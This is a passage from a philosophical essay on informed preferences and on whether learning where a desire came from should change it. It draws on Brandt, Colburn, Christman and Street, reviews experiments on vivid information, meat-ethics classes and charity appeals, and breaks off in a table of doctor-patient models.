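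Together, the replies suggest that Lewis ruled out less than he seemed to. He found a serious problem for one exact equation between desire and belief, but he did not show that there are no moral facts or that nobody can learn them.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had proposed a looser link that is consistent with decision theory, and that he thought Hume's followers and opponents should both accept. A rational person wants a thing to the degree that she expects it to be good. Suppose Ana gives the friend's premise a probability of q. If the premise is true, public health is worth 100 and surgery 20. If it is false, public health is worth 40 and surgery 80. The expected values are:

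Public health: 100q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 60q

Surgery: 20q + 80(1 − q) = 80 − 60q

Surgery ranks higher as long as q is below 1/3. If the friend persuades her to raise q from 0.2 to 0.5, public health rises from 52 to 70, surgery falls from 68 to 50, and she should change her plans.

The premise now works just like the rumour about accreditation, but only because Ana already wants whatever turns out to be good. For a person like that, a moral argument is close to a means-end fact. Another woman might want to operate without wanting to do whatever morality turns out to require. She could agree that the premise has a probability of 0.5 and see no reason to use these numbers in her own calculation.

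### Estimating what Ana would want

An adviser who tries to estimate Ana's informed preference has to take a side in this dispute. If he is a realist, he should count the true moral premises and ignore the false ones, so he has to decide which are true. His estimate of what Ana would want will then reflect his own morality. A utilitarian and a devout Catholic might advise Ana differently, each believing that they had only filled a gap in her knowledge. If the adviser accepts Smith's old view, he hardly needs to ask Ana about anything except her tastes and circumstances, because all fully rational people would otherwise want the same things.

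A follower of Brandt would count the facts about the province, leave out the friend's premise, and try to predict what Ana would then want. He needs to know a great deal about Ana but needs no moral theory. That seems an advantage for an adviser, since Ana can tell him where he has got her wrong. It also means he will never find her mistaken about right and wrong, even if she is.

Someone who thinks moral claims express attitudes could treat the friend's speech as one more thing that might happen to Ana, and predict how she would react. But her reaction may depend on who is speaking and which argument she hears first. In that case, there may be several informed preferences she could have, and no fact about which one is hers.

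A compromise that admits only facts and consistency arguments may be less fair than it looks, because it can still bring in moral premises that didn't come from Ana. Some inconsistencies involve no moral theory. If she wants to live all year in the capital and also all year in the north, she can see that she can't have both. But her remark about patients' addresses conflicts with her plans only if never going north is relevantly like turning away a patient who comes from there, which is a moral claim that plenty of thoughtful people deny. Many of the consistency arguments that unsettle people seem to rely on a claim of this kind.

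One could ask for more than consistency, as Smith does when he says that desires should be general and unified. But he claims only that some intrinsic desires should meet this standard. Personal ideals are an obvious exception, since a woman who wants to be a surgeon need not want anything similar for other people.

Even a real conflict between a principle and a plan doesn't show which one should change. If Ana dreads the north, she will probably qualify her principle, and if she has just been imagining the mother, she may well change her plans. An adviser could get either result by choosing when to point out the conflict. And some people's ends are both coherent and vile, so a consistency argument gives them no reason to change those ends.

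The compromise is therefore unstable as a definition of informed preference, because it either lets in moral premises about which cases are alike or covers only plain contradictions and leaves most ends unchanged. It is more useful as a rule for conversation. An adviser can mention that two things Ana has said seem to conflict, ask whether she agrees, and accept her answer if she says the cases are different. He will not know what she prefers until she has made up her mind.

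## What should happen to a desire when its owner learns where it came from?

Ana wants to be a surgeon because her father used to praise surgeons at the dinner table. Her upbringing is the causal origin of this desire, meaning the process that produced it. Other desires originate in advertising or adjustment to hardship. She learns nothing from this about which programmes lead to a licence, how surgeons spend their nights or what the north needs, so no probability in her calculation changes. Suppose she wants surgery for its own sake, and not just for her father's approval. She may still want it less after thinking about where the desire came from, and it isn't obvious whether that change would correct a mistake or only be a loss.

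*Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn 2015) describes what may happen when people learn that somebody has planted a desire in them. It uses a well-known story about a New Jersey cinema that flashed ice cream advertisements during a film, too quickly for the audience to notice. (The story is untrue, and the researcher behind it admitted faking the evidence.) On hearing about the advertisements, a woman in the audience might find that she doesn't want ice cream after all. She might still want it, for reasons that have nothing to do with the film. Or she might be unable to get rid of the desire and come to see it as an unwanted craving. Any of these could happen to Ana's wish to be a surgeon.

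The owner of a desire need not drop it just because it came from somebody else. Colburn points out that other people have influenced almost everything we want, often harmlessly, as when a friend lends you a CD and you acquire a taste for Handel. Addictions, meanwhile, can develop without anybody's help. So we need a way to tell which histories count against a desire.

### Brandt's four kinds

Brandt picked out four kinds of history that tend to produce desires which would not survive his test of repeated, vivid exposure to the facts. Piper gives examples of each.

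Some desires rest on a false belief. For example, a woman might want to be a stockbroker because she thinks it would satisfy her parents' wish for her to be financially secure, and then discover that they care more about her happiness. This is a poor example of a mistaken end, because the job seems to be a means of pleasing her parents. Hume's example of wanting a fruit because one wrongly believes it tastes good would have been better.

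Other desires come from advertising or the prejudices of a culture rather than from experience of the thing itself. Someone may look down on a low-status job that he would find satisfying if he did it. Ana's wish seems to be one of these desires if she formed it before she had ever been inside a hospital. People also generalise from untypical cases, as when a man avoids all dogs because one bit him. Severe deprivation in childhood may also leave a person with an exaggerated desire for what was missing. Someone who grew up poor may never stop accumulating money, and someone whose family ignored him may need constant recognition.

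Brandt expected such desires to fade mainly through what psychologists call discrimination, learning to respond differently to similar things. Whenever the man meets a dog, he tells himself how it differs from the one that bit him. Ana would remind herself that she enjoyed her father's warmth at the dinner table, and that she won't find it in an operating theatre at four in the morning. If her attraction to surgery had merely spread from her enjoyment of that warmth, it should weaken.

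This is plausible for the man with the dogs, since most dogs he meets will not bite him. It is less plausible for desires that come from deprivation. Piper doubts that a rich man would lose his desire for wealth by reflecting on his early poverty, because the memory might give him reason to congratulate himself. Sennett complained that Brandt's test counts a desire as rational if nothing will extinguish it. The worst childhoods may therefore produce the desires that the test is least able to rule out.

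Discrimination also threatens too many desires. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper imagines an adult who craves condensed milk, to the exclusion of friendship, because he associated it as a baby with being looked after. Brandt would call this craving irrational. But he saw that one could pick apart the associations behind almost any learned desire, including a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. He added the proviso that a desire is irrational only if reflection actually diminishes it. This saves most people's affection for their mothers, but only because the affection is strong, and its history may be no better than the craving's. Piper concludes that Brandt has distinguished psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones.

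### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (2016; first published in 1983), Jon Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. He was concerned with theories in which justice depends only on whether people get what they want. Under such a theory, there is nothing wrong with keeping the grapes from a fox who doesn't want them. But the fox stopped wanting them because he was convinced that he would never get them, so it is hard to use his preference to justify keeping them from him.

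In the usual fable, the fox falsely believes the grapes are sour, and somebody could correct him by handing him one. It is harder to know what to do for a fox who has lost his taste for grapes. Colburn describes a woman in a sexist workplace who gradually stops wanting to run the company and sincerely prefers a less powerful job, without necessarily being wrong about either job.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that such preferences undermine people's autonomy because they have covert explanations, which are necessarily hidden from the people who hold them. The woman thinks she prefers the smaller job on its merits. Colburn contrasts her with someone who deliberately sets out to change her own desires, which Elster calls character planning. If Ana had wanted to be a ballet dancer, grown too tall, and decided to take an interest in something else, the explanation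 for her new interest would not have been hidden from her.

On Colburn's account, if someone learns the covert explanation for her preference and still keeps it, she must have other reasons, so the explanation was probably wrong or is no longer true. This doesn't seem to follow, because the reasons people give may not be the ones that moved them. In the choice-blindness experiments, people gave reasons for choices they had never made. Similarly, a woman who wants a smaller job because she has given up on a bigger one could hear about the effects of sexism, point to her shorter hours and friendly colleagues, and still want the smaller job because she has given up.

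Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences that philosophers dismiss as irrational are fully rational and worth pursuing. He would separate the good ones from the bad by asking what the person thinks of her preference on reflection. This test gives a sensible answer about ballet, since Ana could know exactly why she lost interest and be glad that she did. It is less reassuring about the woman at work, whose standards for judging her preferences may have sunk along with her ambitions. Bruckner admits that not just any reflection will do, but he thinks that requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding.

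Some of this disagreement may come from treating two questions as one. Costella, in *A Choice Pump Argument for Adaptive Preferences*, suggests that philosophers have confused whether an adaptive preference is rational with whether it contributes to a person's well-being. It may be rational for the woman to want a job she can get, even though she would have had a better life in a fairer company.

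An adviser who told her why she had lost her ambition might take away her contentment without getting her promoted. If other companies do promote women, he could tell her that instead. It is an ordinary fact about her options, and she can decide whether to take up her old ambition again without hearing his theory of how she lost it.

### Would she have objected?

John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) proposes a test of autonomy that depends on the person's own view of her history. According to the conditions quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.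 Christman later added that she must be minimally rational about the desire now.

Suppose Ana had noticed at the age of nine that her father's praise was making her want to be a surgeon. She would probably have been delighted. If so, she passes the test, and the wish is her own even though she did not choose it.

But the test is about the process, and people can dislike a process while valuing its result. Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, mentions that he might love being able to play the piano but hate how his old teacher taught him. His later versions of the test therefore depend on whether the person would feel alienated from the desire itself, given how she came to have it. He also concedes that hypothetical tests are unreliable, because accidents can affect what someone would have done. Ana's answer, for example, might depend on whether she had quarrelled with her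 father that morning.

L. W. Sumner included a similar requirement in his theory of well-being, which holds that a person's life goes well for her if she is happy with it and her happiness is authentic. *Well-Being* (Hawkins 2015) explains that her happiness is authentic only if learning where her values came from would not undermine them. Sumner had in mind people such as beggars and dominated housewives, who say they are satisfied with very little. *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen 2008) quotes his diagnosis that such people "have never had the opportunity to form their own values at all". If there is no sign of this and a person is well enough informed, Sumner takes her word about how her life is going.

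In *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, Hawkins describes a case in which knowledge of origins works as Sumner would hope. In Deepa Mehta's film *Water*, set in India in the 1930s, Hindu widows have to live in poverty in a special home. A young man named Narayan tells Shakuntala, one of the older widows, that these rules contain no religious insight and that families invented them to save the cost of feeding widows. She is shocked, but by the end of the film she asks him to help a seven-year-old widow escape.

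But Hawkins thinks many people who shouldn't pass these tests would pass them. She imagines a girl whose loving parents send her to a school that teaches every day that women should be subservient and severely punishes girls who think for themselves. Her parents also forbid her to speak to neighbours with other views. The girl trusts her parents, so she doesn't resist, and she wouldn't have resisted even if she had watched it all happening. To object to one-sided teaching, she would already have to value open inquiry, and nobody has taught her to. Christman himself raises a version of this problem for Robert Young's proposal that a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning how she acquired it. Fierce enough conditioning could make her identify with it even then.

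An attitude can also do harm without having a suspicious history. Hawkins adapts the story of Quoyle, from E. Annie Proulx's novel *The Shipping News*, and makes him a shy, awkward boy who feels rejection more keenly than most. His parents admire good-looking go-getters. To escape their disapproval, he adopts their standards, fails to meet them, and comes to despise himself. Nobody has indoctrinated him, and his own temperament explains much of his self-contempt, so it is hard to say that the attitude isn't his. He also might not think better of himself if somebody explained all this to him.

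One could therefore ignore where a desire came from. In *Autonomy and History* (2014), Mikhail Valdman holds that a desire is autonomous if the person has deliberated and decided that it is worth keeping and acting on. Ana could then set aside the dinner table and think about surgery itself. This is attractive advice for Ana, but the girl from the strict school might also deliberate and decide to keep everything she had learned there, and her desires would then count as autonomous too.

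### What a desire would have to track

Suppose a man believes it is half past four because he looked at the station clock, then learns that the clock stopped last week. It may still be half past four, but he no longer has any reason to think so. This is a simple debunking argument, which undermines a belief by showing that its source would have produced it whether or not it was true.

Ana's wish to be a surgeon is a desire, not a belief. If Hume was right that desires can't be true or false, her father's praise can't have led her away from the truth in the way the stopped clock might mislead the man. Anyone who wants to debunk her wish has to explain what it should have been tracking.

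Ana may take her enthusiasm for surgery as a sign that she would enjoy it. Suppose that three in ten people who consider surgery would enjoy it, and that they are four times as likely as the others to be as keen as she is. Her keenness then raises the odds that she would enjoy it from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of about 63%. If she learns that her father's praise would have made her equally keen whether or not she would enjoy surgery, her keenness is no longer evidence, and she should return to 30%. She shouldn't go lower, because nothing about the praise suggests that she would dislike the work. If she has already spent a month in a hospital and loved it, that is much better evidence than her father's praise.

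Brandt's list makes sense if desires are meant to predict enjoyment, because an advertisement, a bad experience with one dog and a hungry childhood are all poor guides to what something would be like now. But if Ana wants to be a surgeon whether or not she would enjoy it much, she isn't relying on any such prediction.

A moral realist might answer that desires should track what is really good. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution makes this answer hard to defend. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, because ancestors who cared for their children and avoided injury left more descendants. Darwin had speculated that if people lived like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. If selection had nothing to do with independent truths about what is good, our values could be even roughly correct only by an extraordinary coincidence.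 The realist could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could detect what was good. Street replies that this is a scientific hypothesis, and a worse one than the simpler explanation that caring for children helped the children survive.

Street concluded that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on what creatures like us value. On her view, there is no independent truth for our values to match, so their evolutionary origin doesn't discredit them, and she did not conclude that people should stop caring for their children. A realist may reply that calling natural selection a poor guide to the good already assumes something about what the good is. Whoever is right, the argument applies as much to friendship and the avoidance of pain as to surgery, so it gives Ana no special reason to doubt her choice of career.

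The realist could ask more narrowly why her father admired surgeons. If it was because one had saved his brother's life, his praise was at least a response to something worthwhile, but it probably wasn't if he admired their cars. Surgery might be just as good a career in either case.

Rejecting Ana's wish because of the cars would be a genetic fallacy, which means judging a thing by its origin instead of its merits. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are poor evidence about molecules, but chemists had other evidence for the ring. Not every appeal to origins is a fallacy, though. The man at the station had only the clock to go on, so he was right to care that it had stopped.

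Learning something can also make a person lose a desire without giving them a reason to lose it. *Desires based on false beliefs* (2010), a blog post about informed-desire theories, describes a hypothetical man with a brain implant that will make him want to eat grass as soon as he learns something new about plant biology. His present diet depends in a sense on his ignorance of botany, but this doesn't affect what he ought to eat. Ana may react to her past in a similar way. Perhaps any explanation of her wishes would embarrass her into dropping them.

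Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, holds that reasoning can change a desire only if its premises include another desire. On this view, the fact that her father praised surgeons gives Ana a reason to reconsider only if it bears on something else she wants. She might want to choose a career without trying to please him, or she might want work she will enjoy and have been treating his opinion as evidence that she would enjoy surgery. Shakuntala's case seems similar, since she presumably accepted the rules for widows because she wanted to live as her religion required and believed that it required them. People who think that reason can judge ends directly would accept other cases in which a desire's history gives its owner a reason to reconsider. But if the history doesn't connect with anything Ana believes or cares about, and she cools towards surgery anyway, it has probably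 caused the change without giving her a reason for it.

Ana could test this by imagining that an aunt she dislikes had been the first to talk about surgeons. If that would have put her off just as much, she is probably reacting to the people she associates with her wish.

### Choosing which history to tell

Every desire has a history. In *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, Copp observes that we might have no values if our culture, families and friends had not shaped them. He doesn't think this influence undermines anyone's autonomy.

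An adviser who wants Ana to become a nurse can therefore influence her without inventing anything. He can bring up her father whenever she talks about surgery, and never mention that a television series first drew her to nursing, or that she wants to live near her family because of a homesick year at boarding school. If he keeps this up, her wish to be a surgeon may come to seem like something that happened to her, while her other wishes still seem like her own. Narayan's history of the rules for widows may have been accurate, but he hoped to marry a widow, and he presumably didn't give Shakuntala a history of his own belief that widows should be free to marry.

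The adviser could not avoid this by telling Ana where all her desires came from. That would take too long, and if Brandt was right about how discrimination works, she might become less attached to many things she has no reason to give up. A more practical rule would be to treat competing ends alike, so that if he tells her where her interest in surgery came from, he also tells her where her interest in nursing came from. He would still have to choose his words carefully, because "your father inspired you" and "you wanted your father's approval" could describe the same dinners.

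He could also leave the subject alone until Ana asks about it or appeals to her own history, for instance by citing her father as an authority on what surgeons do. Even then he would often be guessing. He can look up a programme's accreditation, but not whether Ana would have wanted to build bridges if her father had admired engineers.

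## Which kinds of information change what people want in experiments?

Brandt's theory predicts that vivid, repeated exposure to facts will remove some of people's ends. Anyone who fears that an adviser could put Ana off surgery with a film or a sermon makes a similar prediction. Experiments by doctors, psychologists and philosophers show that films, arguments and stories can change what people say they want, and sometimes what they buy, but it is much harder to tell whether an end has changed. Someone who chooses differently after a film may want something new, or she may instead have learned what the thing she wanted is like or started thinking about something she already knew.

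### Watching a patient with dementia

In 2007 and 2008, researchers at four Boston clinics asked 200 people aged 65 or over what care they would want if they developed advanced dementia. They could choose care that would prolong their lives by any available means, more limited treatment, or care meant only to keep them comfortable. Everyone heard a spoken description of the disease, and 94 of them, chosen at random, also watched a video of a patient with it. In the video group, 86% chose comfort care, compared with 64% of those who only heard the description. When the researchers asked again six weeks later, 6% of the video group and 29% of the others had changed their minds.

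This is fairly good evidence that seeing a condition can affect people's preferences more than hearing about it. But the video also seems to have taught people about dementia, since those who saw it knew more afterwards. According to *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care*, a review of such tools, videos of this kind explain that people with advanced dementia can't communicate, walk or feed themselves. A man who had asked for life-prolonging care might have imagined himself forgetful but still chatting with his grandchildren. If he never wanted to live without being able to talk to them, the video corrected a belief about what he was asking for without changing his ends.

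The second interview makes it less likely that the video merely shocked people, since a shock would probably have worn off in six weeks. It also suggests that many of those who only heard the description had no settled preference. If so, the video may have helped people make up their minds. However, a stable preference can still be poorly informed, because viewers can see what a patient has lost but not how much the patient minds.

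The review *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions* includes a later trial by El-Jawahri and colleagues (2016) of 246 hospital patients who already had advanced heart failure. All of them heard a description of the possible goals of care, and half also received a six-minute video and a checklist. In the video group, 22% chose life-prolonging care, compared with 41% of the others, and 68% said they would forgo resuscitation, compared with 35%. The video group also scored higher on a knowledge test, 4.1 against 3.0. The video may have given some of the patients who turned down resuscitation a means-end fact, such as how rough the procedure is or how often it fails, without changing how much they wanted to live.

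Neither trial isolates the effect of vividness, because the people who watched a video learned more facts than the people who didn't. To isolate it, researchers would have to give everyone the same facts and vary only the vividness of the presentation.

### Bone-crushing accidents and a snail

In the first experiment in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, Smith and Shaffer (2000) gave 45 students a text about the dangers of smoking, drinking and overeating. The plain version stated that alcohol slows people's reactions and makes accidents more likely. One vivid version mentioned "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", and another described reactions slowing "to a snail's pace". Students who read the version with the bloody accidents later recalled an average of 6.5 arguments, while those who read the snail version or the plain version recalled 4.2. Smith and Shaffer concluded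 that a vivid image helps people remember a message if the image fits the message's subject.

Their second experiment, with 288 students, tested whether vivid images also affect how people weigh arguments. Half the students read good arguments that airlines should not tell the public about every terrorist threat, and half read poor ones, such as that panicking passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. All the students then rated the policy from 1 to 9.

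| Version of the text | Poor arguments | Good arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.67 | 5.75 | 2.08 |
| Vivid, with images that did not fit | 4.08 | 5.27 | 1.19 |
| Vivid, with images that fitted | 3.90 | 6.49 | 2.59 |

Fitting images seem to have made readers pay more attention to the quality of the arguments, while images that didn't fit distracted them. The effect appeared mainly in students who did not particularly enjoy thinking hard. Across all the students, only the difference between the two vivid versions was statistically reliable.

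The fitting images did more for good arguments than for poor ones, which is mildly encouraging for an adviser who wants to describe things vividly. But an image counted as fitting if it supported the conclusion, whether or not it was accurate. One fitting image, "a zit-faced Bozo" making prank calls, is no evidence that most threats are pranks. The students also gave their ratings within minutes, and few of them can have cared much about the policy, so we can learn little about ends from the experiment.

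### One girl or many

Other researchers have tested vividness by comparing an identified person with a statistic. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports field experiments in which people gave more to an identified victim than to victims described by numbers. The best-known appeal used a photograph of Rokia, a poor girl in Mali. People who also read how many others needed help gave less than people who saw only Rokia. This looks like a modern version of Hume's point that particular ideas move people more than general ones.

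Two replications have cast doubt on the finding. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the work and found no support for it. They estimated the effect at zero, and even at the top of the confidence interval, identifying the victim would explain about 0.3% of the variation in donations. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated a different well-known experiment with 2,003 Americans. They found that participants were no more willing to help a single identified victim than a single unidentified one.

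These failed replications remove some of the most quoted evidence that vividness by itself changes how much people want to help. A photograph of a child might still make some people give, because both replications compared one appeal with another, and each appeal might have raised more money than no appeal.

### An hour on the ethics of meat

Ana's friend combined figures, a moral principle and an appeal to her feelings. Ethics teachers often do the same. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether this kind of teaching affects what students eat. They divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an essay by James Rachels arguing that people's enjoyment of meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, discussed it for fifty minutes,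 and could watch a video that included footage from farms. The other group had a similar class on giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat after the class on meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect.

About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 students, so they did not have to rely on what students said they ate. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99 to leave out most snacks. The share of these purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Many students seem to have cut down a little, and only one appeared from the receipts to have become vegetarian.

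The researchers also sent students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant and found no effect. Eighteen of 185 students in one group and 18 of 188 in the other used the voucher for a meal without meat. But only a third of the students used their vouchers, so this test could easily have missed a small change.

The receipts only weakly support the obvious explanation, that the students bought less meat because they became convinced that eating it is wrong. The correlation between a student's opinion and the share of later purchases that included meat was −0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation. Even a stated plan to avoid factory-farmed meat had a correlation of only −0.22 with what students bought. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some students may have already thought meat was wrong and only now made a plan to act on it, while others may have changed neither their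 beliefs nor their plans but found ham less appealing.

The teaching assistants who led the discussions of meat were all vegetarians, and their students may have followed their example. Scientific American reported that Schwitzgebel suspected social influence had mattered most and rational argument least, though his co-authors thought reason played a bigger role. Strohminger, quoted in the same article, could not rule out some unknown difference between the groups, and thought even a real effect might be easy to reverse.

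*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) tested some of these explanations in a second experiment. The researchers taught the same essay to 730 students, showed the video to about half of them, and used mostly teaching assistants who ate meat. The share of students who thought factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the video made no detectable difference. At the end of the class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid such meat for 24 hours, and 36% did so in the classes that saw the video, compared with 41% in the classes that didn't. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of these students, whom they compared with 226 who had not taken the courses.

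| Share of all purchases that included meat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, discussion and video | 29.6% | 20.9% |
| Essay and discussion only | 29.8% | 25.1% |
| No class on meat | 30.7% | 30.4% |

The decline without the video was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers counted only purchases of at least $4.99. So the video might have added to the effect on purchases, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Students bought less meat whether or not their teaching assistant was a vegetarian, so the assistants' example is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Students may still have influenced each other. The share who pledged ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another, and in one room a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest.

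It is unclear whether any student's ends changed, because students might buy the same meatless lunch for any of three reasons. Most of them presumably disliked animal suffering before they read Rachels. Any of these who had not known what happens on factory farms learned a means-end fact, namely that their lunch contributed to something they already opposed. For any who knew but rarely thought about it, the class shifted their attention. Only a student who had not cared about animals, and now did, would have acquired a new end.

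Another experiment suggests that the size of a change in behavior doesn't help much in telling whether information changed people's ends or only corrected their beliefs about means. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, Jalil and colleagues (2020) taught some economics students for about 55 minutes about the effects of meat on the climate and the health benefits of eating less of it. Most of this information was about means, at least for students who already cared about the climate or their health. Meat's share of their campus meals fell from about 58% to 54%, which is similar to the drops in the ethics classes.

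The class on charity may have had the opposite of its intended effect. Its students read an essay by Singer against spending money on luxuries, and afterwards they were slightly less inclined to avoid such spending than students in the class on meat. They might have resented the criticism. But the researchers also suggest that the students had learned what giving up luxuries would involve, because Singer counts spending $200 a month in restaurants as a luxury. If so, some had liked the idea of living simply until they knew what it required.

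### Arguments for giving money away

Online experiments make it easier to separate the effect of arguments from the effect of teachers and classmates. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, told American adults that they might win $100 and asked how much of it they would give to an effective charity. Some first read a philosophical argument based on Singer's comparison between distant children and a child drowning in a shallow pond. Others saw an appeal with a photograph of one child, and some got both. Among the 975 people in the analysis, those who saw no appeal promised an average of $35.66, those who read the argument $41.83, and those who saw the photograph $45.51. The difference between the argument and the photograph was not significant, and combining them did not reliably increase donations further.

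The argument's effect was modest, and the researchers called it significant on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-tailed test. Those who had read the argument rated their moral responsibility to help poor children at 3.34 on average, compared with 3.28 for those who saw no appeal, and they reported no more sympathy. If the argument had given people a new end or convinced them of a duty they had not recognised, at least one of these ratings would probably have risen more. It seems more likely that the argument reminded people of an existing concern just before they decided how much to give. But the ratings may have been too crude to detect a small change.

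Stories can have about the same effect as arguments. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) reports four experiments in which people read an argument for donating, a story about a child whom donations had helped, both, or a neutral text such as a passage from a physics textbook. Every version with the story, and some with only an argument, raised donations by about $1 out of a possible $10. The effect seemed to depend on how absorbed readers were. That would fit the idea that vividness matters, but an absorbing text can also be easier to understand and remember.

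*Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports a study in which researchers collected 90 arguments for giving to charity and had 8,982 people read one each. Arguments did better if they mentioned children, described what a donation would achieve, or pointed out that a small sum could do a great deal of good. Appeals to religion, experts, the reader's self-interest or the equivalence of all people were less closely linked to giving.

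These arguments therefore owed much of their effect to information about means. Someone who already wants children to be healthy can learn from such an argument that a few dollars will pay for a mosquito net. Mentioning the moral premise that all people matter equally was a weaker predictor of an argument's effect. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers used the arguments as people had written them, and those that mentioned children often had several other good features. Readers may also have already agreed that people matter equally, in which case stating the premise would not have changed their minds.

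A small gift from a prize that someone may never win is also weak evidence about their ends. One person might give $5 and never think about poverty again, while another might keep the $10 because she already gives away a tenth of her salary.

### Telling people what influenced them

There is much less evidence about the effect of learning where a desire came from. Researchers do not seem to have told people how they came to have a desire they had held for years, then checked some months later whether they still had it. In the closest experiments, researchers tell people about a bias that most people share, or about an influence on a choice they have just made.

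Small and colleagues taught some people that donors give more to identified victims than to statistical ones. These people then gave less to identified victims but no more to statistical ones. Similarly, if an adviser tells Ana about her father, she might lose interest in surgery without becoming more interested in anything else. But if Maier and colleagues are right, people may not have favoured identified victims much in the first place, so it would be unwise to rely on this result.

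Loewenstein later ran a more direct test with other colleagues. They gave people a hypothetical form about end-of-life care with one option already selected, which usually makes people more likely to choose it. They told some participants about this influence before they filled in the form and others afterwards, and let the second group revise their answers. The preselected option still affected what people chose. Perhaps they had no strong preference and were happy to leave the form as it was, like the woman in Colburn's cinema who still wants ice cream after hearing about the hidden advertisements. However, the result may not apply to a childhood ambition, which has a much longer history than a choice on a form.

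Psychologists have also used evolution to cast doubt on people's moral reactions. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, had people read about consensual sex between adult siblings, followed by a strong or a weak argument that it was acceptable. The strong argument explained people's disapproval by the evolutionary history of their disgust. It persuaded people more than the weak one, but only if they had time to think about it. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two preregistered replications, which tested 347 and then 717 Czech students and gave some of them two minutes to reflect. The extra time did not change how well the arguments worked. The strong argument did slightly better than the weak one in the larger group and no better in the smaller group.

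The argument for charity that Lindauer and colleagues used also contains an evolutionary explanation of why people care more about victims who are near them. The argument raised donations, but no participants read a version without the explanation, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

### Separating the three kinds of change

None of the usual measures is enough to show that someone's ends have changed. Stated attitudes were a poor guide to behaviour in these experiments. Students' opinions about meat were only weakly related to what they bought, and people gave more to charity without reporting more sympathy. Actual choices are better evidence of a change, but they don't show what changed.

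How long an effect lasts gives some evidence about what caused it. If an argument only draws attention to a fact, its effect should fade once people stop thinking about it. In the first experiment on meat, the effect did not fade. Meat made up 47% of the larger purchases in the two weeks after the class and 45% over the whole period afterwards, which lasted about seven months for some students but only weeks for most. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that Jalil's students had returned to roughly their earlier habits by the end of the year, although Jalil and colleagues have since reported a reduction that lasted three years. But a lasting effect could come from a new belief as easily as from a new end. It could even come from attention, if a student remembers the class whenever she queues for lunch.

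A more informative test would offer people a choice that separates their possible reasons. The campus restaurants did not advertise any humanely raised meat. If they had, a student who objected only to the suffering on factory farms might have bought it, but one who had come to find meat disgusting would not have. A student worried about her heart would have had no reason to prefer it to ordinary meat.

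Researchers could test the role of attention by adding a group that learns nothing new. These students would write down what they already know about factory farms instead of getting an essay or a video. If they also bought less meat, a reminder would be enough to explain much of the effect.

Asking people beforehand what they would want under various conditions would help to distinguish a new belief from a new end. Before describing dementia, the Boston researchers could have asked each person what care they would want if they could no longer speak, walk or recognise their family. Suppose a woman said she would want only comfort, but then chose life-prolonging care for dementia because she did not know that dementia could leave her in that state. If the video changed her choice, it corrected a belief. If she had said she would want to live even in that state, and changed her mind after seeing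 somebody in it, that would be much better evidence that the video had changed an end, although she might still say that she had not really understood the question until she saw the patient.

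## How have medicine and public policy tried to correct means and leave ends alone?

A doctor can't test by experiment whether the facts she gives a patient will correct his plans or change what he wants. Since the 1970s, American courts and medical ethicists have mostly told doctors to supply the facts and let patients decide according to their own values. Some economists and lawyers who advise governments have adopted a similar rule, that officials may correct how people pursue their goals but should leave the goals alone. The rule works well for people who know what they want, but critics in both fields have pointed out that many people don't when the advice begins.

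### One patient and four doctors

Emanuel and Emanuel's *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992) described four ideals of how a doctor should advise patients, which the Council of Europe's *Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship* still uses. The 1992 paper's example is a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer that has not reached her lymph nodes. She has recently divorced and gone back to work. Surgeons can remove the whole breast, or remove only the lump and follow the surgery with radiation, and her chances of survival are the same either way. It was unclear at the time whether chemotherapy would also help her.

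| Model | What the doctor assumes about the patient's values | What the doctor tells this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Doctor and patient share an objective standard of what is best | Keep the breast, and have radiation and chemotherapy |
| Informative | She knows her values and lacks only facts | Here are the survival figures, and there are trials you could join |
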